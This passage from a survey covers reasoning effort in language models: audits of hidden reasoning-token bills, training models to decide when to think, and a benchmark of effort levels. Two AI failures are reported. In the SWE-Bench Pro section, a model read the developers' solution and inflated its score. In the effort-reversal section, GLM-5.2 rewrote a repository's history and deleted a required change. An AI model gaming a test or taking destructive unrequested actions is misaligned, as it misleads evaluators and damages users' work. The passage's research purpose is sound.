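Two early proposals for checking that count appeared in 2025. In *CoIn*, the provider divides the reasoning into blocks and commits to them cryptographically, and a third party tests whether sampled blocks are relevant to the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* proposes estimating from the question and the answer how long the reasoning should have been, so that an auditor can flag bills far from the estimate.

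In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues defeated both auditing methods. They passed *CoIn*'s checks by repeating the real reasoning many times, which inflated the count by 1,469% on average and would turn an honest $100 bill into about $1,569. A provider could inflate the second method's estimate by 247% by giving the auditor misleading training data. Even when customers could read all the reasoning, a provider could overstate the count by about 51%, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to do this, as *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows, but providers would still earn more for longer text.

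Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a system to provide such evidence. The user signs an authorization, and the companies that pass on or process a request sign each handover, so an auditor can match every charge to a real call. Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof ties the token count to what the model ran. A version with signed receipts needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request outside the model, which is very little compared with a minute of reasoning. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted deceptions.

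Even an accurate bill can include unnecessary reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could secretly add "think as many steps as you can" to a request and charge only for tokens that were actually generated. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods on visible answers. Each made the answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points.

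Chen and colleagues also built a test for this, which sends a question twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction lengthens answers much less if the service already pads them. In trials, the test caught 85.1% of padding on average, with false alarms below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. Some of those providers may have meant to improve their answers, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed lengthening, whatever the motive. Applying the same test to hidden reasoning would mean relying on the provider's own token count.

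Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls, including tokens, number of steps and behaviour. Verifiable charges would stop overcharging, but the credence-goods experiments suggest they would do little to prevent undertreatment, which is the greater danger for the tenant.

### Should users learn to wait?

The Decoder argues that people have learned to equate speed with quality, and that OpenAI should educate them instead of giving in to that belief. It advises anyone who wants good answers to avoid ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which cut the model's thinking short.

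According to The Decoder, most users don't know that models with different abilities exist, so they can't make an informed choice between them. They also learn little from experience, because a wrong fast answer often looks like a right one. The low use of reasoning before the router was introduced is therefore poor evidence that users had weighed accuracy against delay and preferred speed.

The advice to avoid the button goes too far, though, because thinking longer doesn't always improve the answer enough to justify the wait. It doesn't for a question like the capital of France. Impatience is also sometimes reasonable, since waiting can disrupt the user's work. TechRadar's reviewer reports getting distracted after about ten seconds and forgetting the original task. A provider can reasonably tell users that waiting 40 seconds would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 95%, but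 if someone who knows this still wants the fast answer, the provider has no mistake to correct.

### When someone else bears the risk

That reasoning depends on the user bearing the loss. Suppose a carer asks for a quick conversion of a patient's medicine dose. With the figures used earlier, 40 seconds of checking avoids $80 of harm, so it is worthwhile unless each second of waiting costs more than $2. The carer's preference for speed shouldn't settle whether the assistant checks, because the risk falls on the patient, who had no say.

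Requiring the assistant to think longer whenever others might be harmed would be a bad general rule. Contracts, emails and software nearly all affect someone else, so the assistant would constantly override users who want a quick answer. In an emergency, the delay may hurt a patient more than the small chance of an error would. A carer who finds the assistant too slow may also do a calculation without it.

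The assistant can often avoid the conflict by giving a fast answer, marking it as unchecked, and continuing to work. With GPT-6, ChatGPT can already begin a response while it is still thinking. Giving an unchecked answer first is risky if the carer may act on the first number within seconds. When the assistant is about to act, for instance by sending a payment, it can answer immediately and delay only the payment. Making users wait against their wishes is easiest to defend when the possible harm is serious and hard to undo, a short check would clearly reduce it, and the assistant explains the delay.

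### Sharing the decision

An automatic default with an override leaves routine choices to the assistant. ChatGPT Business has a setting that controls whether the assistant thinks longer on its own when a user has selected Instant. Sometimes an administrator, rather than the user, has the override. Under earlier rules for company accounts, OpenAI let administrators redirect automatic reasoning to a smaller model, though employees could still select the full model if their workspace allowed it.

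User overrides work better against too much thinking than too little. Users who are tired of waiting can press a button to end the thinking, but a plausible answer after two seconds gives them no reason to ask for more.

Showing users how much the assistant reasoned would help with this. Anthropic's API reports the number of thinking tokens in each response, so a developer could show the tenant that the assistant gave the date without any reasoning. The count doesn't show whether the answer needed more thought, but a user with a lot at stake can use it to decide when to ask for a second look.

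Users can also set a limit and let the model choose within it. With Anthropic's task budgets, Claude receives a running count of the tokens left for a whole task and paces its work accordingly. In the security example, it finishes after using 19,000 of the 100,000 tokens allowed. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it rather than stop mid-action. For a firm limit, developers can cap the output of each request or set a maximum cost at which an agent's session pauses, as *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes.

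These limits suit long tasks better than short questions. The smallest task budget is 20,000 tokens, or nearly seven minutes of output at 50 tokens per second. Users also tend to know their deadline in minutes and would have to convert it into tokens or dollars.

These settings are also all upper limits, but the tenant who is about to give notice needs a minimum amount of checking. No effort level guarantees that, so the tenant has to ask for it in the prompt and hope the model does it, or send a second request to check the first answer.

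## How models are trained to vary their thinking

In 2016, Alex Graves of Google DeepMind proposed adaptive computation time, a method that lets a neural network learn how many computation steps to use on each piece of its input, with a small penalty for each step. Developers of language models now pursue the same aim with reasoning tokens. They train a model either to decide for itself whether to think or to follow an effort setting chosen by a person or program.

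Both kinds of training rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for that problem, gives each response's "advantage". Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does little to discourage long responses, so developers have to add something that favours shorter ones.

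### Learning whether to think

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) began with a small test of whether thinking was always useful. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters answered each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, 16 times with thinking and 16 times without. Its accuracy was about the same either way on the three easiest levels, and slightly higher without thinking on the very easiest. Thinking raised the success rate on more than half of the problems only at the hardest level.

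They then set out to train models to skip thinking wherever it didn't help. Their objective has a goal and a constraint:

maximize the share of responses that skip thinking, provided that average accuracy is at least that of the original model

A strict constraint is awkward to train on, so Zhang and colleagues turned it into a trade-off. Each response gets this advantage:

advantage = δ (only if the response skips thinking) + 1 (only if the answer is right) − the original model's success rate on that problem

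They estimated the success rate before training, from 16 responses to each problem. The bonus δ was 0.05 in the main experiment. If the original model solves a problem 90% of the time, a right answer scores 0.10 with thinking and 0.15 without it, while a wrong answer scores −0.90 with thinking and −0.85 without it. Skipping thinking therefore scores higher on average whenever it lowers accuracy by less than δ, here five percentage points.

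This is another form of the decision rule for further thinking, where δ is the cost of thinking divided by the cost of an error. If 40 seconds of thinking cost 40 cents, the right δ is 0.05 for a user who would lose $8 by a wrong answer, 0.40 for the idly curious tenant, who would lose $1, and about 0.0001 for the tenant about to give notice, who has $3,000 at risk. AdaptThink uses one δ for everybody, so on a lease question where thinking adds 15 points, a model that followed its rule would think for both tenants.

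The method also has to deal with a cold start. The original model practically never skips its reasoning, so ordinary reinforcement learning would produce no fast answers for it to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the first token of each response themselves during training. In half of the responses it was the marker that ends the reasoning section, and in the other half it was a word that typically starts a chain of reasoning, such as "Alright". The model wrote the rest. Importance sampling, a standard correction, accounts for the model not having picked those first tokens. The average response on MATH-500 fell below 2,000 tokens with this forced split, but without it the average fell only to about 3,500 and then rose again.

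After training on 40,000 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed as follows. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and AIME is a difficult American competition for high-school students.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Responses that skip thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 83.1% | 978 | 480 | 86.9% |
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 4,887 | 1,782 | 76.8% |
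| AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 31.0% | 12,073 | 6,679 | 40.4% |

On average, responses became 53% shorter and accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.1% and 2.3 points.

The saving is large, but the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the model chooses well, because the training also gave it practice in mathematics. Another method, which shortened the reasoning but never skipped it, gained 2.0 points after training on the same problems. The bonus seems to have reduced accuracy. With δ at zero, the small model gained 5.5 points and its responses were 32.8% shorter. With δ at 0.1, its responses were 64.5% shorter, but its accuracy was half a point below the original model's. The trade-off therefore doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds.

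Even with no bonus, the model skipped thinking on 70% of the grade-school problems and half of the MATH-500 problems, but on almost none of the AIME problems. It learned to roughly distinguish easy problems from hard ones when rewarded only for correctness.

Some of the saving also came from shorter thinking. Zhang and colleagues tried the small model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, which it hadn't trained on. It used 39% fewer tokens while skipping thinking on only 16% of the questions. The original model averaged 1,724 tokens with thinking and 208 without, so skipping at that rate would by itself save about 14%. The rest must come from shorter reasoning. AdaptThink's reward has no term for the length of the reasoning, but training cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens, and a response that hadn't reached an answer by then got no reward for correctness.

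Other methods from 2025 take different approaches to getting the model to use both modes. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) compares several of them. Thinkless first trains a model to imitate two others, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, and gives each style its own control token. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it weights the control token separately, because otherwise that one token would count for little beside the thousands after it. Like AdaptThink, AutoThink uses only reinforcement learning, but it trains in several stages. AdaCoT, which isn't in that comparison, has separate penalties in its reward for unnecessary thinking and for skipping necessary thinking, so a developer can penalize one mistake more than the other.

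### How one mode drives out the other

All of these methods have to prevent what Kassenaar and colleagues call routing collapse. The model chooses its mode with a single token, and that choice reinforces itself. If fast answers receive slightly more reward at some point in training, the model chooses them more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce them. Soon the model stops producing long responses, so it can't learn which problems they would have been better for. Long responses can crowd out fast ones in the same way.

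Kassenaar and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had to begin each response with the label Short or Long. In every version they tried, it settled on one label within 30 to 50 training steps. Without an extra reward for Short it always chose Long, and with too large a reward it always chose Short. The label also no longer indicated length, since responses labeled Short averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those labeled Long.

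They trace the failure to the puzzle. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens whether the puzzle was easy or hard, and when the model failed, using more tokens didn't help. Choosing between short and long thinking couldn't have improved the results, so the model had nothing to learn from that choice. A model can learn when to think only if its training set contains some problems that need thinking and others that don't.

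Their second attempt used competition mathematics, where difficulty varies more, and three labels: NoThink, Short and Long. It combined several safeguards:

- During a forced warm-up, two of the eight responses to each problem had to use each label, and the model wrote the remaining two freely. A response with no label lost half a point. The model began to write labels of its own after about 20 steps.
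- Each brief mode had a hard limit, 1,024 tokens for NoThink and 3,000 for Short. An answer that came later counted as wrong, so the model couldn't write "Short" and then reason at length.
- A balance term raised the advantage of right answers in modes that the model was using less than a third of the time, and lowered that of wrong answers in modes it was overusing. It never penalized a right answer or rewarded a wrong one.

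The reward also depended on the label. A right answer earned up to 1.3 points in NoThink mode, up to 1.2 in Short and always 1.0 in Long. The NoThink and Short rewards shrank with every token, so the highest reward came from NoThink below about 800 tokens, from Short between 800 and 3,000, and from Long above that.

The model kept using all three modes in each of three training runs, even though Kassenaar and colleagues equalized the rewards for the last third of training and phased out the balance term. On MATH-500, the average response shortened from 4,796 tokens to 2,811 (41%), and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model used NoThink mostly on the easiest level and Long mostly on the hardest, although it had not been shown the levels.

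They also compared this adaptive model with three others that had the same training but each always used a single mode. Matching its accuracy on MATH-500 with the fixed-mode models would take 27% more tokens. This is better evidence for adaptive thinking than a comparison with an untrained model, because all four models had the same practice in mathematics. On AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning, the adaptive model did no better than the fixed-mode models.

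The arithmetic of the training algorithm can also cause collapse. Most of these methods build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same problem. It calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model gives four right answers to an easy problem, three fast ones that earn 1.2 points each and a long one that earns 1.0. The average is 1.15, so the long answer gets an advantage of about −1.7, and training makes it less likely even though it was right. Because of the division, shrinking the bonus for speed from 0.2 to 0.002 would give almost exactly the same advantage.

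Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* by calculating the advantage from correctness alone, then adding a small bonus for right answers without thinking. In the example, the three fast answers get the bonus and the long one has an advantage of zero, so training no longer discourages it. Kassenaar and colleagues instead leave out the division, so small differences in reward stay small.

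Xu and colleagues correct a second bias. Standard GRPO divides each response's influence by its length, so a token in a chain of 20,000 counts for far less than one in a reply of 200. They adjust these weights and, as in Thinkless, give extra weight to the control token. Their 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models scored 3.7 and 3.6 points higher than versions that always think, and used 40.6% and 43.9% fewer tokens. When they applied AdaptThink to the same starting models, it saved nearly as many tokens but gained only 0.9 points on the smaller model and nothing on the larger. They also tried a separate router that sent each problem to a thinking or a non-thinking model. Scores fell by 4.3 and 6.8 points, and the router saved only about a quarter of the tokens. These results favour letting the answering model choose whether to think, at least in mathematics.

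### Comparing the choices with chance

A model can save tokens by thinking less often, whichever problems it picks. A useful benchmark is therefore the accuracy it would reach if it thought on the same share of problems, chosen at random. This is easy to calculate when researchers report accuracy with thinking always on and always off. A model that scores 90% with thinking and 70% without should score about 80% if it thinks on a random half of the problems.

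The results of Xu and colleagues allow this calculation, as do those of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*. Kim and Lee's team first fine-tunes a model on its own right answers, some with reasoning and some without, so that it can produce both. They then use reinforcement learning to train only the first token, which determines whether the model reasons. They estimate that this takes about 2% of the computing that AdaptThink needs.

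In the table, "fine-tuning only" means the model has learned to imitate both kinds of response but has had no reinforcement learning. The chance column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model and training | Test | Problems with thinking | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B, fine-tuning only | MATH-500 | 57.6% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B, full method | MATH-500 | 30.2% | 84.6% | 66.4% |
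| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B, fine-tuning only | AIME 2024 | 45.8% | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B, full method | AIME 2024 | 96.3% | 28.1% | 25.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, 8B, fine-tuning only | MATH-500 | 53.5% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, 8B, full method | MATH-500 | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, 8B, full method | AIME 2024 | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |

Fine-tuning on examples with and without thinking teaches these models to do both, but they choose between the two no better than chance. Reinforcement learning teaches them to choose. The benefit of better choices is harder to measure in Xu and colleagues' work because their training also improved the answers themselves. Kim and colleagues' method leaves the answers mostly unchanged, so its 3.3-point advantage on MATH-500 is closer to a measure of the choice alone.

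On AIME 2024, the same model did no better than chance at picking which problems needed thinking, although it had learned that AIME problems need it more often than MATH-500 problems do. It also skipped thinking far too often, on 44% of the problems, and scored more than 21 points below the 74.4% it would have reached by always thinking. Kim and colleagues found that the model's confidence in skipping was only a weak guide to whether its answers were right, and they recommend treating the method as an adjustable router.

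A model can also think too little after it has decided to think. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) train the decision to think and the amount of thinking together. A right answer earns a bonus, which is largest if the model skips thinking. If it thinks, the bonus shrinks with every token, and it shrinks faster on problems that the original model usually solves. Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus only slightly on hard problems.

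Shim and colleagues argue that earlier methods save tokens by sacrificing accuracy on hard problems. They retested AdaptThink's 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving it three attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It solved 44.7%, compared with 46.0% for the original model, and used 59% fewer tokens. Results varied by several points from run to run, so this difference is too small to show whether AdaptThink reduces accuracy on hard problems. Their own model solved 56.0% and used 28% fewer tokens than the original.

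However, DeepScaleR, an ordinary reasoning model trained on the same set of problems without any reward for skipping thought, solved 58.0% of AIME problems and used even fewer tokens than When2Think. Most of When2Think's improvement on AIME may therefore come from further training in mathematics, especially since it thought on every AIME problem. On an easier set of altered grade-school problems, When2Think was about as accurate as DeepScaleR and used 23% fewer tokens.

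### Choosing when to think before using a tool

*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated online shop, which is closer to most requests to an assistant than mathematics problems are. A customer asks about an order or a product, and the model has to call the right tool, such as a product search, with the right details. The researchers, who work at PayPal, used Qwen3-8B, an open model that thinks by default, and tested it on 2,510 tool calls from 367 conversations.

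The first attempt used plain preference training, which shows the model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Right calls counted as better than wrong ones, and among right calls the shorter response counted as better. This preference for shorter responses did not teach the model to leave out the reasoning altogether, and it went on thinking before every call.

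Ada-RS changes which pairs the model sees. For each request it samples responses with and without thinking and scores them like this:

reward = 1 (only if the call is right) − α × share of sampled responses that are right × sentences of reasoning

The constant α sets the size of the penalty. If nearly every sampled response gets the call right, the request is probably easy, and the full penalty applies to each sentence of reasoning. If few do, the penalty is almost zero. Ada-RS then keeps mainly the pairs with the largest difference in reward, so that training concentrates on clear cases.

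This alone also failed, as the model still thought before every call and its accuracy was only 63.8%. Ge and colleagues then added a second term to the training objective, so that training made the better response more likely in absolute terms as well as relative to the worse one. The model learned to be selective, thinking before just 6.1% of calls. Accuracy rose to 89.2%, and the average output fell from 452 tokens to 88. When the parts of the method were compared, the added term appeared to be the main cause of the selectivity, with the choice of pairs strengthening it.

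It isn't clear how much the remaining 6.1% contributed. The untrained model was much less accurate with thinking switched off, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same calls to answer without thinking. Such a model might have done nearly as well. The test also scores each call separately, although a customer who wants a refund needs a series of correct calls. Ge and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether customers got what they came for.

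### Learning to obey an effort setting

A model that follows an effort setting leaves part of the decision to someone else, and it has to be trained to follow that setting. According to Raschka, developers can do this by fine-tuning the model on prompts that specify an effort level, paired with responses of matching length. They can also use reinforcement learning that penalizes length more heavily when the prompt specifies low effort, and many developers probably use both methods.

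OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its gpt-oss models to respond to the effort keyword ("low", "medium" or "high") in their system prompt. Raschka suspects a combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The same words would have little effect on a model without such training, because it wouldn't have learned to connect them with a particular length of reasoning.

Qwen3's developers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning section, which let users turn reasoning on or off. They then found that the model could also answer from incomplete reasoning, though they hadn't trained it to do so. When the reasoning reaches a chosen number of tokens, software ends it and inserts an instruction to answer, and the model gives the best answer it can from what it has so far.

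NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra to handle such interruptions. It cut finished chains of reasoning off at random points and attached the original answers, so that the model learned to reply from incomplete reasoning. NVIDIA did not train the model to produce the inserted end marker, because it wanted the model to cope with interruptions without learning to imitate them. An interruption limits the user's wait, but it happens regardless of how close the model is to a solution. For the tenant with the lease, it might come just before the model reaches the minimum term.

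Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026), learned its effort levels from token budgets. As Raschka describes it, the developers estimated a starting budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with a checkable answer, the reward was:

- 1 for a right answer within the budget
- 0 for a wrong answer within the budget
- −1 for any response that exceeds the budget, right or wrong

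The developers first trained versions for maximum effort with generous budgets, then reduced the budgets to get high- and low-effort versions. They did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, producing nine specialist models. Finally, they trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine, each in response to its own effort instruction.

This reward acts as a deadline, scoring a late right answer below a wrong one given on time. Suppose the model is close to its budget and could guess now with a 20% chance of being right. If it continues, it will either finish in time with the right answer or overrun. Continuing is the better choice only if its chance of finishing is above 60%, because an overrun loses a point. If an overrun scored zero, any chance above 20% would be enough. The penalty suits a user with a real deadline, but it also rewards guessing.

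A model that always trains under a tight, fixed budget can also get used to short solutions and lose the ability to benefit from longer ones. To avoid this in an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, the same company alternated between training periods with a budget and periods without one. It applied the budget to a problem only once the model was solving it reliably. This cut output by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

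Inkling, an open model from the company Thinking Machines, takes a number instead of a keyword. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* gives the range as 0.0 up to but not including 1.0, with named presets such as "low" at 0.3, "medium" at 0.6 and the default, "high", at 0.9. During reinforcement learning, each task came with an effort value in the system message, and the developers penalized the model for every token it generated, using a smaller penalty per token at higher effort values.

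| Model | What sets the effort | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | a keyword in the system prompt | not published |
| Qwen3 | an on-off switch, or software that interrupts the reasoning | examples with and without reasoning |
| Kimi K3 | an instruction for low, high or max effort | a token budget for each problem, with a penalty for exceeding it |
| Inkling | a number from 0.0 to just below 1.0 | a charge per token that falls as the number rises |

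### A price for every token

Thinking Machines hasn't published Inkling's exact reward. Raschka suggests that it has roughly this form:

reward = score for the task − λ(e) × tokens generated

Here *e* is the effort value and λ(e) is the penalty per token at that value. This penalty varies with the requested effort, whereas De Sabbata and colleagues used a fixed one.

This subtracts a penalty for computation from the reward. For a given penalty per token, the model maximizes its reward by following Horvitz and Breese's stopping rule, with computation measured in tokens instead of seconds.

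The two tenants show how large the penalty per token would have to be. Suppose again that a second of waiting costs the user one cent and that the model generates 50 tokens in that time, so each token costs 0.02 cents. Dividing this by the cost of an error converts it to a score on which a right answer is worth one point. The curious tenant would lose a dollar from an error, so the penalty is 0.0002 points per token. The penalty for 2,000 tokens of reasoning is then 0.4 points, more than the 0.15 points the reasoning adds to the expected score, so the model should answer at once. For the tenant with $3,000 at risk, the penalty is 3,000 times smaller. It comes to about 0.0001 points for the same reasoning, so the model should clearly go ahead.

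A single number can therefore represent both the stakes and the importance of saving time. This is also a sensible way to divide the decision, because the user or developer sets the number and the model judges how much further reasoning would help with the particular request. A keyword can do the same more coarsely if each level corresponds to a different penalty for reasoning time in training. Interrupting the reasoning can't, because it applies the same limit to every request, however hard.

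Nobody can yet look up the right value on Inkling's scale. The scale has no units, so a user who would give up five minutes to avoid a mistake can't tell whether that means 0.6 or 0.99. Thinking Machines advises developers to try a range of values on their own tasks. It also warns that a higher value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response in any single case. The penalty for longer thinking during training shaped only the model's average behaviour.

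### What the rewards leave out

Most of the detailed experiments on whether to think used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3 has, and the results may not carry over to larger models. Kim and colleagues also tried their method on a 32-billion-parameter model, using coding and science tests. After training, the model still thought on 92% of the problems and lost three points of accuracy, so there was little to gain from letting it choose. Raschka left most of the research on reasoning budgets out of his survey because it looked to him like proofs of concept that might not work well in practice. The large open models are better evidence that effort settings can be trained, but their makers publish too little for anyone to compare the methods fairly.

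The training relies on mathematics because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a program can check the answers, which lets researchers measure how much thinking helps a particular model on each problem. They can't do this for most other requests. Two lawyers might disagree about whether the advice on a lease was right, and a request for help with a condolence letter has no right answer to check.

Models carry some of what they learn over to other subjects, but unevenly. AdaptThink's small model improved on MMLU. Kim and colleagues used only mathematics to teach an 8-billion-parameter model when to think. Its score on a coding test fell from 49.5% to 35.4% because it often skipped thinking it needed, but it lost only 3.4 points on graduate-level science questions.

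The rewards in the experiments on whether to think contain only correctness and some measure of length or thinking. Like the rewards of De Sabbata and colleagues and of He and Feng, they include nothing about the user, such as how much is at stake or how urgent the answer is. Effort settings let someone supply that information, provided the person knows the setting exists and chooses it well.

A developer might extend Inkling's training by replacing the number with a sentence about the user's situation, such as "I'm sending the notice tonight", in the system message or the conversation. The penalty per token could then depend on that sentence, so training would reward the model for looking for such clues. The algorithm would hardly need to change, but the developer would need to know how much people who write such things value saving a minute and avoiding a mistake.

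## The same tasks run at different effort levels

Training determines what an effort setting does on average. Researchers have to run the same model on the same task at several settings to see how effort affects that task. Sun and colleagues did this with eight models in October 2026. Several smaller comparisons, some with newer models, help test their conclusions.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

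The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each worked on four sets of tasks:

- AIME 2026: 30 competition mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with four attempts at each
- Terminal-Bench 2.1: 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, with one attempt at each
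- SWE-Bench Pro: a sample of 44 problems from real software projects, with one attempt at each

Sun and colleagues repeated these attempts at each effort level they tested. They did not run the four proprietary models at max effort because of its price. For each model and benchmark, they kept the same tasks, prompts and software for running the agent, and changed only the effort setting.

SWE-Bench Pro's original environment contained each project's history, which could include the developers' own solution to the problem. Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its score at low, eliminating its 16-point gain from extra effort. All eight models scored lower at their top effort setting in the corrected environment than in the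 original.

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the lowest setting with reasoning switched on and at the highest setting tested.

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
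| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3 → 90.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 → 95.3 | 56.2 → 69.7 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

More effort usually improved scores, often by a lot on mathematics. The agent results are much less certain. With 89 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 75% runs from 65% to 83%, and with 44 tasks it is wider. SWE-Bench Pro also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which puts the highest effort settings at a disadvantage.

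### Tasks lost at higher effort

Models sometimes failed tasks at a higher setting that they had solved at a lower one. When Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. The total can rise despite such losses. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions overall at medium than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

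Reversals like these can happen by chance, so they don't show that longer thinking made the models worse at those tasks. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four attempts at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed, and still found losses at every step up in effort for all five models they checked. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 from high to xhigh.

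Chance can affect the results even with four attempts at each setting. A model that solves a task 20% of the time at both settings will, in 24% of such comparisons, solve it at least once at the lower setting and never at the higher one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. But the cause makes little difference to a user who pays for the top setting and gets a single run, because that run can still fail where a cheaper one would have succeeded.

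In a few cases, the record shows how extra work led to a failure. On a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote the project's history and removed a change that the test required it to keep. Its lower-effort run passed. Models also did more checking at higher effort, often without changing the outcome. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest effort to 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

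### The cost of extra effort on easy tasks

To measure unnecessary spending, Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Most of the increases they describe for agents were much smaller. Going from low to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench multiplied the cost by 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

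Longer reasoning accounts for only part of that rise. An agent sends the history of its work back to the model at every step, and Sol took 28.4 steps on average instead of 14.7. Its charges for input tokens alone went from $0.17 to $0.60.

A user can't tell beforehand which tasks are in this easy group, which contained only 10 to 20 of the 44 tasks in the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. The result still bears on whether models should decide for themselves when to think longer. Claude Sonnet 5 used adaptive thinking at every setting above none, so it could have thought briefly about easy tasks at any of them, but its spending on those tasks tripled. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that a model can leave unspent.

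Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On agent tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 steps instead of 5.4. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, reports a similar result. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652).

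Switching thinking off did not always lower the score either. With thinking disabled, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the same as at xhigh effort and 18 points more than at low effort. It may have done some of its reasoning in the visible text.

### Asking the model to choose a setting

In the self-routing test, Sun and colleagues gave each model a task description and a list of effort levels. They told it that longer thinking costs money and takes time but can decide whether a hard task succeeds. They then asked it to estimate the lowest level at which it could still solve the task, without starting work or explaining its choice. Most models made the choice while running at low effort.

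Self-routing showed no consistent advantage over random allocation in cost or accuracy. Kimi K3, for example, solved 79.5% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks with either method, and self-routing cost 3.1% less.

The test used a single prompt with off-the-shelf models. Training might improve the choice, but the right stopping point depends partly on how an attempt happens to go, which even a trained model can't predict from the question. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, had six open models reason about each question 16 times. They cut every chain of reasoning at many points and asked for an answer at each. The share of tokens after the most accurate point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question.

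They also worked out the best results that three kinds of control could achieve with perfect choices. Choosing where to stop each attempt did at least as well as setting a token limit for each question, which did at least as well as deciding beforehand whether to reason. This order follows from the definitions, since a controller that can stop anywhere can also do whatever the other two can.

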